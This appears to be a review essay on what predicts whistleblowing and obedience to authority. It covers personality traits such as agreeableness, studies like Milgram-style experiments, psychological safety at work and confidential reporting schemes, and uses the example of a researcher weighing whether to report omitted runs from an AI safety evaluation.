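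### Loyalty and concern for outsiders

Personality traits describe how people usually behave, but someone deciding whether to report a colleague may think more about whom she has obligations to. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) argue in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* that potential whistleblowers have to choose between fairness to people outside their group and loyalty to those inside it. They tested this on a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered.

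The main result is based on far fewer people than the total surveyed, because most employees had seen nothing wrong. In the previous year, 3,770 had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity or obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 (47%) had reported it to someone with authority, and 1,312 had reported it to nobody. Dungan and colleagues compared these two groups, leaving out people who had told only friends, family or co-workers, or who had not answered clearly. About 60% of the observed problems were waste, and only 4% were dangers to public health or safety.

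Of 14 possible influences, concern for others had the largest positive association with reporting. Each additional point on its five-point scale was associated with 1.32 times the odds of reporting, while each additional point of loyalty was associated with 0.88 times the odds. Among the people compared, 57% had reported. From that rate, one more point of concern for others corresponds to a reporting rate of about 64%, and one more point of loyalty corresponds to about 54%.

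Both measures need careful interpretation. The measure of concern for others included a statement about standing up for other people's rights despite the risk of ridicule, which is close to a description of whistleblowing. Other statements were about public service and making a difference in society. None was directly about fairness, although Dungan and colleagues treat the measure as closely related to it. The loyalty questions asked how much a decision to report would be affected by worries such as getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation or damaging relationships with co-workers.

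Those worries are probably the closest any of these studies comes to what people mean when they say agreeable colleagues keep quiet. The effect was in the expected direction, but it was small and barely significant, and it weakened further once the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Doubts about whether a problem was serious enough, or whether there was enough proof, were more clearly associated with silence. The researcher with three odd test runs out of 200 would have plenty of such doubts even if she cared little about her colleagues' feelings.

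Since employees answered after the fact, some may also have been justifying what they had done. Someone who stayed silent, for example, could tell herself that she was being loyal. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked 150 American workers about the same 14 influences before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether these workers thought they would report. The workers could not have chosen their answers about the influences to justify what they said about reporting, but they were only imagining what they would do.

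Experiments that tried to change people's priorities have had mixed results. In earlier work by the same three researchers, encouraging people to value fairness over loyalty made them more likely to report unethical behaviour in an online marketplace. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), whom they also cite, found that reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report. Loyalty can evidently encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whether someone thinks covering up a problem or fixing it would serve the group better.

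### Why intentions mislead

The Amsterdam researchers described their experiment in detail to another 138 students at the same university and asked what they would do. The students' answers were almost the reverse of what the participants had done.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
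| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The students were too optimistic about others, and even more so about themselves. A participant had a few minutes to decide while a serious man in formal clothes waited for a message, and she had already given him her friends' names. The students read a description of all this, but reading it didn't make them feel awkward, so the right answer seemed obvious.

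The influences on intentions to report also differ from those on behaviour, so scenarios may not show which people are more likely to report. They could still do so if everyone overestimated themselves by the same amount. The federal survey asked employees both how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer and what they had actually done, so intentions and behaviour can be compared among largely the same people.

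| Influence | Link with stated willingness to report | Link with actual reporting (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Positive | Positive (1.32) |
| Loyalty | Negative, the strongest of all 14 | Negative but weak (0.88) |
| Fear of reprisal | Negative | None (1.00) |
| Importance of awards, advancement and other benefits | Positive | None clear (1.05) |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | None clear | Negative (0.83) |
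| Importance of anonymity and protection | None clear | Negative (0.85) |

People's answers about their willingness to report suggest that fear of reprisal matters and doubts about the evidence don't, but their answers about what they actually did suggest the opposite. Fear may still discourage reporting, because employees who cared most about anonymity and protection did report less. But in an imagined case the wrongdoing is usually presented as fact, so people have no reason to wonder whether they have misunderstood what they saw.

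Other researchers have found the same mismatch. Dungan and colleagues cite two studies in which people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more willing to report hypothetical wrongdoing, and a field experiment on actual reporting that found the opposite. The meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran is the broadest evidence. Individual studies had linked whistleblowing to the seriousness of the wrongdoing, the ethical climate of the organisation and the fear of retaliation. According to Bartuli and colleagues, once the meta-analysis separated intentions from behaviour, only a stronger ethical climate increased actual whistleblowing, and only slightly.

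The results on Emotionality may be another example. In Amsterdam, more fearful and sentimental students were, if anything, less likely to report, while in the hospital scenario such people were somewhat more likely to say they would. Perhaps people easily feel sympathy for patients they read about, but feel afraid only when they face a real experimenter. Neither result is strong enough to rely on, but a recruiter who used the scenario to choose brave employees might choose the wrong ones.

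Memory has its own biases. People may forget embarrassing silences or remember a passing remark to a supervisor as a formal report. Observing behaviour in a laboratory avoids both problems, but students who will never see the experimenter again are in a very different position from employees who have to keep working with the same people.

### Which results hold up

The next table gives the results for the broad traits. The first three columns of figures show correlations with reporting, and the last column shows odds ratios from the regression with all six traits, where 1 means no link.

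| Trait | Norwegian recall survey | Amsterdam experiment | Charity game | Hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.05 (Big Five) | 0.07 (HEXACO) | not measured | 1.01 (HEXACO) |
| Honesty-Humility | not measured | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.09 | not measured | 1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.11 | not measured | 1.37 |
| Neuroticism (Big Five) or Emotionality (HEXACO) | −0.09 | −0.25 | not measured | 1.44 |
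| Openness | 0.09 | 0.23 | not measured | 1.16 |

No trait has a clear effect in more than one column. Extraversion predicted remembered whistleblowing in Norway. In a 2025 survey of 243 people, 105 of whom had observed wrongdoing at work, it was also the most useful of the Big Five for predicting how people respond. It made little difference in the Amsterdam experiment and none in the hospital scenario. This may be because outgoing people come across more wrongdoing, or have more people to tell about it, and neither matters when a researcher gives everyone the same case. Extraversion would then affect how many reports an organisation receives, but not how likely someone is to report a given case.

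Honesty-Humility has the largest single correlation with whistleblowing, but that correlation comes from a game about illicit money. The preference for internal channels is the one result that has appeared twice, though both times people were only imagining what they would do. The federal survey does not support a simple moral explanation of that preference, because neither loyalty nor concern for others predicted whether people who reported wrongdoing went outside the organisation. They were more likely to report internally if they thought the organisation treated people fairly and had taught them how to report.

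The plain correlations for agreeableness are all close to zero. Fischer and colleagues suggest a reason why this might happen even if the trait matters. Agreeable people should be quicker to judge that a practice is wrong and to feel responsible for stopping it, but more reluctant to expose their colleagues to outsiders. Suppose 60 of 100 agreeable employees felt obliged to act and 10% of those went to a regulator, while 40 of 100 less agreeable employees felt obliged to act and 15% of those went to a regulator. Each group would make six external reports, so the correlation between agreeableness and external reporting would be zero, even though agreeable employees were more likely to feel obliged to act and, when they did, less likely to go to a regulator.

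To test this, researchers would need to measure Big Five agreeableness and follow people through each stage, from noticing a problem to choosing whom to tell. The hospital study measured the narrower HEXACO trait and found no link between it and either decision. That is evidence against a simple effect of patience and forgiveness, but it is little evidence either way about kindness.

A result near zero also does not rule out a modest effect. In the hospital scenario, the 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from an odds ratio of 0.65 to 1.56. If a participant had an 88% chance of disclosing, one more point of agreeableness could change that to anything from 83% to 92%. Nobody has yet measured agreeableness in a large group of people who had all noticed the same serious problem at work.

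## Why might agreeable people go along with harm?

The correlations between agreeableness and reporting are close to zero. This could be because concern for victims pushes agreeable people towards reporting while concern for colleagues holds them back. Which concern is stronger may depend on the situation.

### Four phases of a decision to report

Fischer and colleagues describe in detail how this could happen. They started from Dozier and Miceli's 1985 six-step model, which was based on research into why bystanders help in emergencies, and merged the steps into four phases. In each phase, some feature of the situation makes certain traits matter.

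| Phase | What makes it hard | Predicted effect of Big Five agreeableness on external reporting | Other Big Five traits expected to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing something and judging it wrong | Moral ambiguity | Raises it | None |
| Feeling responsible for acting | Other people know too | Raises it | Conscientiousness raises it |
| Choosing a response | Loyalty to the organisation | Lowers it | None |
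| Weighing costs and benefits | Acting helps others but hurts oneself | Raises it | Neuroticism lowers it |

In the third phase, they expect agreeable people to prefer raising the matter inside the organisation to going outside it, as long as both seem about equally effective. They make no prediction for HEXACO agreeableness.

Suppose the researcher with the three odd test runs now doubts the whole safety evaluation, which concludes that the model is ready for release. If she is agreeable in the Big Five sense, she should be quick to think of the users who could get hurt and to see the omission of those runs as wrong. Several colleagues have seen the same results, but she should be less inclined to leave the matter to them. She would probably talk to the person who designed the evaluation and then to her manager, but going to a regulator would feel like a betrayal. The users' interests should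 still count for a lot when she considers what objecting could do to her career. A less agreeable colleague might never decide anything was wrong, but if he did, he would probably feel less torn about calling the regulator.

People can go through the phases out of order. Fischer and colleagues give the example of someone who feels responsible but can't think of a way to correct the wrongdoing, then decides it was never her responsibility because that is more comfortable. An agreeable researcher may be especially prone to this if her manager has dismissed the concern and she has ruled out going to an outsider.

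The strength of each effect should also depend on the workplace. A written code that lists unacceptable practices reduces ambiguity, so traits should matter less in the first phase. They should also matter less in the fourth phase if people can report anonymously. Few codes specify how many strange test runs should stop a release, so people evaluating an AI system probably rely a lot on personal judgement.

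Fischer and colleagues collected no new data to test this theory. Their third phase may also be too simple. They treat internal reporting as the option that spares one's own group, but in a small team the person who hears the concern is often the one it would embarrass, so agreeableness could discourage internal reporting too.

### The fake game show

The best-known evidence that agreeable people go along with harm comes from a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1960s, Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and about 65% went up to the maximum. A French team moved this procedure to a television studio. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) later traced the participants and measured their personalities in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*.

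A polling company recruited 80 adults from Paris and the surrounding area, and the researchers excluded four who already knew about Milgram's work. The other 76 received €40 each and believed they were helping to test a pilot show, with no prize money. A supposed producer paired each participant with another "player", an actor, and rigged the draw so that the participant always asked the questions. The actor had to remember 27 pairs of words and gave 24 wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the participant had to deliver a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460 volts.

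The shocks were fake, but from 80 volts participants heard recorded grunts from the next room, followed by screams and pleas to stop. After 380 volts the actor refused to answer, and after 420 there was no sound. If a participant hesitated, the host, a weather forecaster from national television, urged them on up to five times, with lines like "the rules say you must go on".

In the three versions where the host stayed on stage, between 72% and 81% of participants continued to the end. In one of these, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and said the game was too immoral to continue. The host dismissed the objection, and 74% of participants still continued to the end. When the host left the stage at 80 volts, two of seven participants continued to the end.

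About eight months later, the researchers contacted the 69 people from the versions in which the host had stayed and offered them €20 to take part in a telephone survey. Of these, 66 took part (35 men and 31 women), not knowing that the survey was connected to the game show. They described themselves using a checklist of 40 adjectives. Because most participants had reached the maximum, the researchers used rank correlations, which compare the order of people's scores and so are less affected by this bunching.

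| Trait | Correlation with the strongest shock given | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks, as predicted. Both results held when the researchers analysed all five traits together. Bègue's explanation, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *How self-control can actually unleash your dark side*, is that people who are used to being agreeable and organised "find it more difficult to disobey".

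Across these three versions, about 77% of participants went to the end. If the correlation between being in the more agreeable half and going to the end were 0.26, roughly 88% of that half would have done so, compared with 66% of the less agreeable half. That is a large difference, but most of the less agreeable people would still have continued to shock someone who had stopped responding.

The result for agreeableness is also fragile. With 66 people, the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a very strong relationship. The p-value of 0.039 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, even counting only the two traits the researchers had made predictions about. Conscientiousness, with a p-value of 0.006, would still be significant. However, the agreeableness scale was not very reliable (0.68), so the true relationship may be stronger than 0.26.

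Another problem is that participants took the personality test after the experiment. Someone who remembered shocking a screaming stranger might have described herself as especially kind to make up for it. Bègue and colleagues acknowledge that taking part could have changed people's dispositions, but they think a large effect is unlikely because the Big Five traits are fairly stable and the test came eight months later.

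The stronger result, for conscientiousness, fits poorly with the four-phase model. Fischer and colleagues expect conscientious people to feel more responsible for stopping a wrong, and conscientious employees do seem to speak up slightly more. Perhaps what conscientious people do depends on what they think their duty is. In the studio, the host kept telling participants that the rules required them to continue and that the production team took responsibility. A conscientious researcher might likewise feel obliged either to report the three runs or to finish the evaluation by the agreed date.

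Obeying is also different from staying silent, since most of the Amsterdam students who reported the experimenter had first done what he asked.

### Related experiments

Similar experiments give little support for a general link between agreeableness and obedience. The Amsterdam study found no clear role for HEXACO agreeableness, though that is a narrower trait. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites a Milgram-style experiment by Zeigler-Hill and colleagues as linking obedience to extraversion and neuroticism, two traits that made no difference in the game show.

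In the largest recent series of Milgram experiments, Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski tested about 700 people in Wrocław, Poland, using 15 variations over nearly a decade. Grzyb described the results in an interview with Sankowska-Nazarewicz, in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*. Participants first took tests of empathy, belief in a culture of honour, and how far they felt in control of their lives. None of these predicted who would stop. According to Grzyb, those who withdrew early had needed to resist others or defend their views earlier in their lives. He gave no figures for this, and people who have just refused an order may find it easier to remember other times when they stood firm.

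Effects of personality are also hard to detect when most people obey. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that only 4 of 40 people in one condition refused to press all ten switches.

### Compassion and politeness

Part of the difficulty is that Big Five agreeableness covers two different things. The psychologist Colin DeYoung and his colleagues divided each of the five traits into two "aspects". The aspects of agreeableness are compassion, or emotional concern for others, and politeness, a tendency to respect others, follow social norms and avoid aggression. *Development and Validation of the Behavioral Tendencies Questionnaire* describes the 100-statement questionnaire that researchers use to measure the aspects.

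Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, tested these two aspects of agreeableness in games about money. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum and the other has to accept it, polite people and those high in Honesty-Humility divided the money more fairly. In other games, participants saw someone else make an unfair split and could step in by compensating the victim or punishing the offender. Compassion mattered more than politeness in these games, especially for compensating victims.

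An earlier study, *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, also found that polite people gave more. Compassionate people tended to give more only when the decisions were hypothetical, not when real money was at stake. The researchers suggest that such games are too impersonal to arouse much compassion. A researcher looking at three lines in a log file may likewise feel little compassion, since she sees no particular victim.

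If people obey out of politeness, fewer should obey when refusing is made acceptable. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, told 45 people to kill live beetles in an electric coffee grinder that secretly kept the beetles safe. When the experimenter only gave the instruction, 22 of 23 people complied. When he also stressed that the decision was theirs, 7 of 22 complied. This fits the politeness explanation but doesn't prove it, because the reminder may also have made people feel more responsible.

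The evidence that compassion helps people resist an authority is mixed. In *Instrumental harm toward animals in a milgram-like experiment in France*, participants gave what they thought was a painful and eventually lethal chemical to a large fish, which was actually a robot. Most gave what they believed was a lethal dose, and people with low empathy went further. But *Non-significant results as for the association between heart rate variability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 145 people in which empathy did not predict taking part, and the Wrocław team found no effect of empathy either.

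The game show study can't separate politeness from compassion, because its checklist combined words such as "sympathetic" and "warm" with "rude", which lowered the score, into a single measure of agreeableness. The polite participants may have given stronger shocks while the compassionate ones gave weaker ones. Researchers could test this by giving people the two-aspect questionnaire before an obedience experiment.

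### Going along with the group

In the release meeting, the researcher would face a room of colleagues as well as her manager. Kosloff and colleagues studied group pressure by having 102 female students publicly rate how funny some unfunny cartoons were. The students who were more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable conformed more, according to *The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes the same result in terms of stability, a broader trait that combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism.

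The results for agreeableness and conscientiousness match those from the game show, but praising a bad cartoon harms neither the speaker nor anyone else, so people have little reason to resist. In an older study of 50 people, Crutchfield found that conformists tended to be anxious, authoritarian and distrustful. Those don't sound like agreeable people, although his personality measures were less rigorous than modern ones.

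Agreeable people may also be easier to persuade. Bègue and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Habashi and Wegener in which a persuasive message influenced agreeable people more than it influenced others, whether its arguments were strong or weak. This could change the first of the four phases. If a respected colleague says that the missing logs are only a quirk of the test, an agreeable researcher may be quicker to believe it and so no longer have a concern to report.

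But whether conformity leads to harm depends on what the group is doing. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) ran a version of the Amsterdam experiment with 600 students in Palermo. When students faced the experimenter alone, 21% refused to write the misleading recruitment message. Learning that the previous student had refused made little difference, raising the figure to 26%. When two other students, who were actors, openly objected, 76% refused, and some participants admitted that they would have written the message otherwise.

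Bocchiaro and Zimbardo measured right-wing authoritarianism rather than agreeableness. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authorities with conventional attitudes and aggression towards people the authorities target. Students low in authoritarianism were more likely to refuse, as Fischer and colleagues would expect, but the correlation works out at only about 0.17. The two objectors had a much larger effect. In the statistical model, their presence changed the odds of refusing as much as a 63-point difference on the authoritarianism scale would, and students' scores ranged only from 0 to 48.

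### Do disagreeable people make better critics?

Hiring disagreeable people as critics might help if agreeable people find it hard to refuse, but low agreeableness also includes hostility and a lack of concern for others. A disagreeable researcher may have no trouble telling a colleague that his evaluation is badly designed, yet not care much about what happens to users. The best evidence for hiring disagreeable critics is the game show, where less agreeable participants tended to stop earlier. In the four-phase model, however, low agreeableness would make external reporting more likely only in the third phase, and less likely in the other three. The pooled studies of voice also suggest that disagreeable employees challenge how things are done no more often than agreeable ones.

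*Individual differences in social control* (Moisuc, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 1,003 people in total, that tested whether those who confront others over uncivil, discriminatory or immoral behaviour are "bitter complainers" or "well-adjusted leaders". The results favoured the second description. According to Scientific American's *Who Speaks Up in the Face of Uncivil Behavior?*, people who said they would react tended to be independent, socially responsible, self-accepting and better at controlling their emotions. Neither aggression nor empathy was related to speaking up, and the finding on empathy counts against the idea that kind people are especially likely to object.

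Older and better-paid people were also more likely to say they would react, perhaps because they felt more secure. Because participants were predicting their own behavior, some of the association with positive traits may only show that people who think well of themselves also expect to behave well.

Anger may still help people confront wrongdoing in the moment. Fonseca et al. (2013) summarise work by Chaurand and Brauer, who found that bystanders confronted an offender more readily when they felt responsible, thought it legitimate to intervene and felt hostile emotions. A normally patient person can be furious about a particular cover-up, so this doesn't mean employers should look for people who are always angry.

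The psychologist Catherine Sanderson calls people who stand up to a group "moral rebels". In The Conversation's *Here's why some people are willing to challenge bullying*, she describes them as confident, less afraid of embarrassment and less concerned about fitting in. She also says they tend to have high self-esteem, but Scientific American reports that self-esteem was unrelated to speaking up. Both accounts suggest that independence matters, and a person can be independent without being hostile.

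### Autism and the bystander effect

*Autistic employees more likely to speak up about workplace issues, study finds* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study by Lorne Hartman of York University in Canada and his colleagues. They thought that autistic people might be less prone to the bystander effect, the tendency to be less likely to help when other people are present, because other people's judgements influence them less. They gave 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees seven short descriptions of problems at work, ranging from inefficiency to misconduct, with between one and ten other people present, and asked them to rate how likely they would be to act.

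Autistic employees said they would be more likely to speak up than non-autistic employees, and were less likely to say that the presence of others had influenced this decision. When they chose not to act, however, they were more willing to admit that other people had influenced them. York University's *People with autism less likely to succumb to bystander effect* (2023) describes autistic people as less likely to stay silent about gross misconduct, but the researchers measured only what people said they would do. In Palermo, 86% of students who read about the experimenter's request said they would refuse it, about four times the share who actually refused.

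The two groups also differed in age and sex. The autistic participants in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* (Hartman and Hartman, 2024) were 36 years old on average and 70% female, while the others were 23 on average and 47% female. Older people in Moisuc and colleagues' research were more likely to say they would intervene, so age could account for part of the result. Hartman and Hartman adjusted for age and sex, but this is hard to do well with 67 people in two such different groups. Hartman called the results preliminary.

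Hartman and Hartman's own paper appears to use the same participants, so it is not a replication. It adds that autistic employees scored lower on moral disengagement, the habit of persuading oneself that ethical standards don't apply in a particular case (1.4 compared with 1.9 on a five-point scale). People with higher scores were less likely to say they would act, and the link was about as strong in both groups.

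Some autistic people hide their autistic traits to fit in, which researchers call camouflaging. In both groups, people who camouflaged more said they would be more likely to intervene. Hartman's team had thought that camouflaging might instead make autistic people more likely to stay silent, as other people do. Hartman suggested that camouflaging at work may have more to do with showing that one is a responsible employee than with getting along socially.

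## How much depends on the workplace?

In the Palermo experiment, about three times as many participants refused when two other students objected out loud. No personality trait has had an effect nearly that large. Workplaces may influence people in a similar way, since an employee deciding whether to mention a problem has often seen what happened to the last person who did.

Researchers mostly study the workplace's influence through psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis introduced the term in 1965, but later research on psychological safety in teams builds on a study of drug errors in hospitals. The study's main result was the opposite of what the researcher expected.

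### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to show that hospital units with better teamwork make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated how well their unit worked and how its nurse manager led it.

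The units varied from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days, and the rate tended to be higher where the nurse manager was a better coach, with a correlation of 0.74. The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it.

Staff under good managers either made more errors or disclosed more of them. If staff in one unit make 40 errors and disclose a quarter of them, while staff in another make 20 and disclose three quarters, investigators will hear about 10 errors from the first unit and 15 from the second. The second unit will then look less safe, even though its staff made half as many errors.

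How the errors were discovered supports the second explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the order of the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

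With only eight units, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson also couldn't count errors that nobody detected, so she couldn't tell whether open units made fewer. Later research hasn't settled this. Montgomery and colleagues, in *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025), found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies, and point out that a low number of reports can result from either good work or fear.

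Edmondson's units differed a great deal, even within the same hospital. Psychological safety seems to depend heavily on the immediate manager, so a company with an open culture on average could still have one frightened team. Senior managers might not notice, because that team would send them few reports.

Besides fear, lack of time and workplace norms can keep people from reporting problems. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later studied nine hospitals chosen for their reputation for good nursing, and Tucker observed 26 nurses. Each nurse ran into about one problem an hour, usually a small one such as missing supplies. In 93% of cases, the nurses worked around the problem without telling anyone who might prevent the next one. They were experienced and dedicated, but they had little time, and their colleagues thought it rude to bother busy people in other departments.

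### How the workplace compares with personality

In *Psychological Safety* (2017), Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples from studies of what is associated with feeling safe at work. In *Psychological safety* (2024), Capezio, Barends and colleagues collected results from other meta-analyses, including the pooled study of silence discussed earlier. The table compares their figures with those for two personality traits, all corrected for measurement error.

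| Predictor | Outcome | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | Voice, according to Frazier and colleagues | 0.31 |
| Psychological safety | Voice, according to Chamberlin and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Psychological safety | Silence | −0.49 |
| Extraversion | Voice | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | Change-oriented citizenship | −0.03 |

Psychological safety is slightly to moderately more important for voice than extraversion is, and far more important than agreeableness. In the earlier example, 78 of the 200 employees who noticed a problem reported it. The uncorrected correlation in Frazier's data was 0.27, which would mean 26 reporters among the 100 employees who feel less safe and 52 among the 100 who feel safer. For agreeableness, the split was 40 and 38.

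Psychological safety has a considerably stronger link with silence than with voice. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) offer a reason in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. They compared psychological safety with perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. Of the variation in voice that the two could explain together, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. A manager who never gets angry but never acts on anything may therefore have staff who aren't afraid of her but still make few suggestions.

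Sherf and colleagues also followed employees for six months. Feeling safe and feeling that they had an impact predicted employees' later voice and silence, but voice and silence didn't predict later feelings of safety or impact. This makes it less likely that people feel safe merely because they are the kind who speak up.

Still, psychological safety, as researchers measure it, depends on the employee as well as the workplace. Researchers ask employees how safe they feel, and a confident person may feel safe where a nervous colleague doesn't. In the data that Frazier and colleagues pooled, feeling safe had a corrected correlation of 0.35 with proactive personality and 0.17 with emotional stability. They did not report a result for agreeableness.

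They also tested how much psychological safety adds to predictions of voluntary helpful behaviour at work once personality is known. Psychological safety and proactive personality together explained 17% of the variation in this behaviour. Of those 17 percentage points, 7 were attributable only to psychological safety and 4 only to proactive personality, and the other 6 could be attributed to either. Emotional stability added only 1 point to what psychological safety already explained, and openness added nothing.

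The correlations for psychological safety are probably somewhat too high. Its correlation with voluntary helpful behaviour was 0.35 in published studies and 0.26 in unpublished ones. All 217 studies reviewed in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* relied on self-report, and none observed what people did. But surveys about more specific acts give similar figures. Capezio and colleagues list a study of nurses in which psychological safety correlated at 0.36 with reporting incidents the nurses were involved in and at 0.22 with reporting incidents they had only observed.

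### Does a supportive team draw out quiet people?

A good team may matter most to people who would otherwise say nothing, and averages can hide this. LePine and Van Dyne looked for this pattern in *Predicting Voice Behavior in Work Groups* (1998), a study of 441 employees in 95 groups. The group's size, and whether it managed itself, had more effect on speaking up among employees with low self-esteem.

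Capezio and colleagues describe a similar result from a survey of 94 American hospital nurses, each paired with a co-worker. A climate that encouraged safe practices was associated with considerably more voluntary extra work among nurses who didn't see such work as part of their job (a standardised coefficient of 0.52), but there was almost no association among those who did (−0.03). Perhaps people who already consider something their duty do it anyway, while others wait for a sign that it is welcome. But voluntary work includes much besides warnings, and 94 pairs is a small sample for comparing two groups of nurses.

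In the study of early-career nurses mentioned earlier, the pattern was the opposite, and inclusive leaders got a slightly larger response from proactive nurses than from passive ones. These results needn't conflict, because an invitation to speak may be enough for someone who doubts that her opinion is wanted but do little for someone who has no opinion to offer.

The best evidence on agreeableness is still the Chinese study of participative groups by Lee and colleagues. If accommodating people speak up when their group expects it, choosing them would do little harm in an open team and more in a closed one. Nobody appears to have tested this with warnings about serious harm.

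### Training people to speak up

People in aviation tried to change the workplace and the individual at the same time. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how urgent the problem was. American accident investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive.

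Airlines use crew resource management to train crews to share information and challenge one another. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or on flights. But the review couldn't establish whether the training prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most airlines to compare the accident rates of trained and untrained crews.

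Hospitals copied the approach, with less consistent results. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare. The studies in which researchers watched what people did are the most informative.

In two of these trials, researchers trained anaesthetists to challenge colleagues and then put them in simulated operations where something was wrong. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that the anaesthetists challenged others more after the training, although less than the researchers had expected, given that they had told participants there would be chances to practise. Raemer and colleagues found no significant change, and only 25% of their participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist.

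In a third trial, O'Connor and colleagues showed newly qualified doctors videos of senior doctors describing times when they had struggled to assert themselves. Doctors who had seen the videos had more positive attitudes towards speaking up to seniors than doctors surveyed before the training, but their behaviour in exercises with simulated patients did not significantly improve. If the researchers had only used a questionnaire, they might have concluded that the training worked. Thomas and colleagues had better results with broader teamwork training. In a simulated resuscitation, trained staff asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than a control group.

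Results from newer studies are also mixed. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a randomised trial by Stutz and colleagues with 85 operating-room staff in Switzerland. Neither simulation training nor a video significantly improved psychological safety, though the simulation group reported being more willing to speak up. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* covers a study of 36 new nurses. Communication became clearer in both the trained and the untrained group, with no significant difference between them.

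A short course doesn't change the trainee's boss or workload, which may be why the effects are so uneven. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tried changing how managers behaved instead. They randomly divided about 1,000 teams at a pharmaceutical company into three groups. For six weeks, managers in two groups received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings. One group was advised to discuss each employee's personal needs, and the other to discuss obstacles to the employee's work. Managers in the third group received no such emails.

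Psychological safety rose by 2.2% in the teams whose managers were emailed advice about personal needs, and it rose most where it had started low. Advice about obstacles had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The emails cost almost nothing and managers were free to ignore them, so even a small gain is encouraging. But employees did not feel any more able to speak their minds in the wider organisation, and the trial did not measure whether anyone raised more concerns.

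### Confidential reporting

An organisation can also make reporting less risky without making anyone braver. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. The crew reported the incident, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

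The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, which gives an anxious pilot a selfish reason to report. The scheme has collected around two million reports.

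That total can't show what share of problems pilots report, since nobody knows how many they keep to themselves. Hospital results have the same weakness. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a programme by Shapiro and colleagues that taught clinicians to respond to unprofessional behaviour. Reported concerns then rose over three years. Staff may have become more willing to report, or behaviour may have got worse. Another programme, which used case studies and a dramatised medical error, did not significantly change staff attitudes or behaviour towards reporting.

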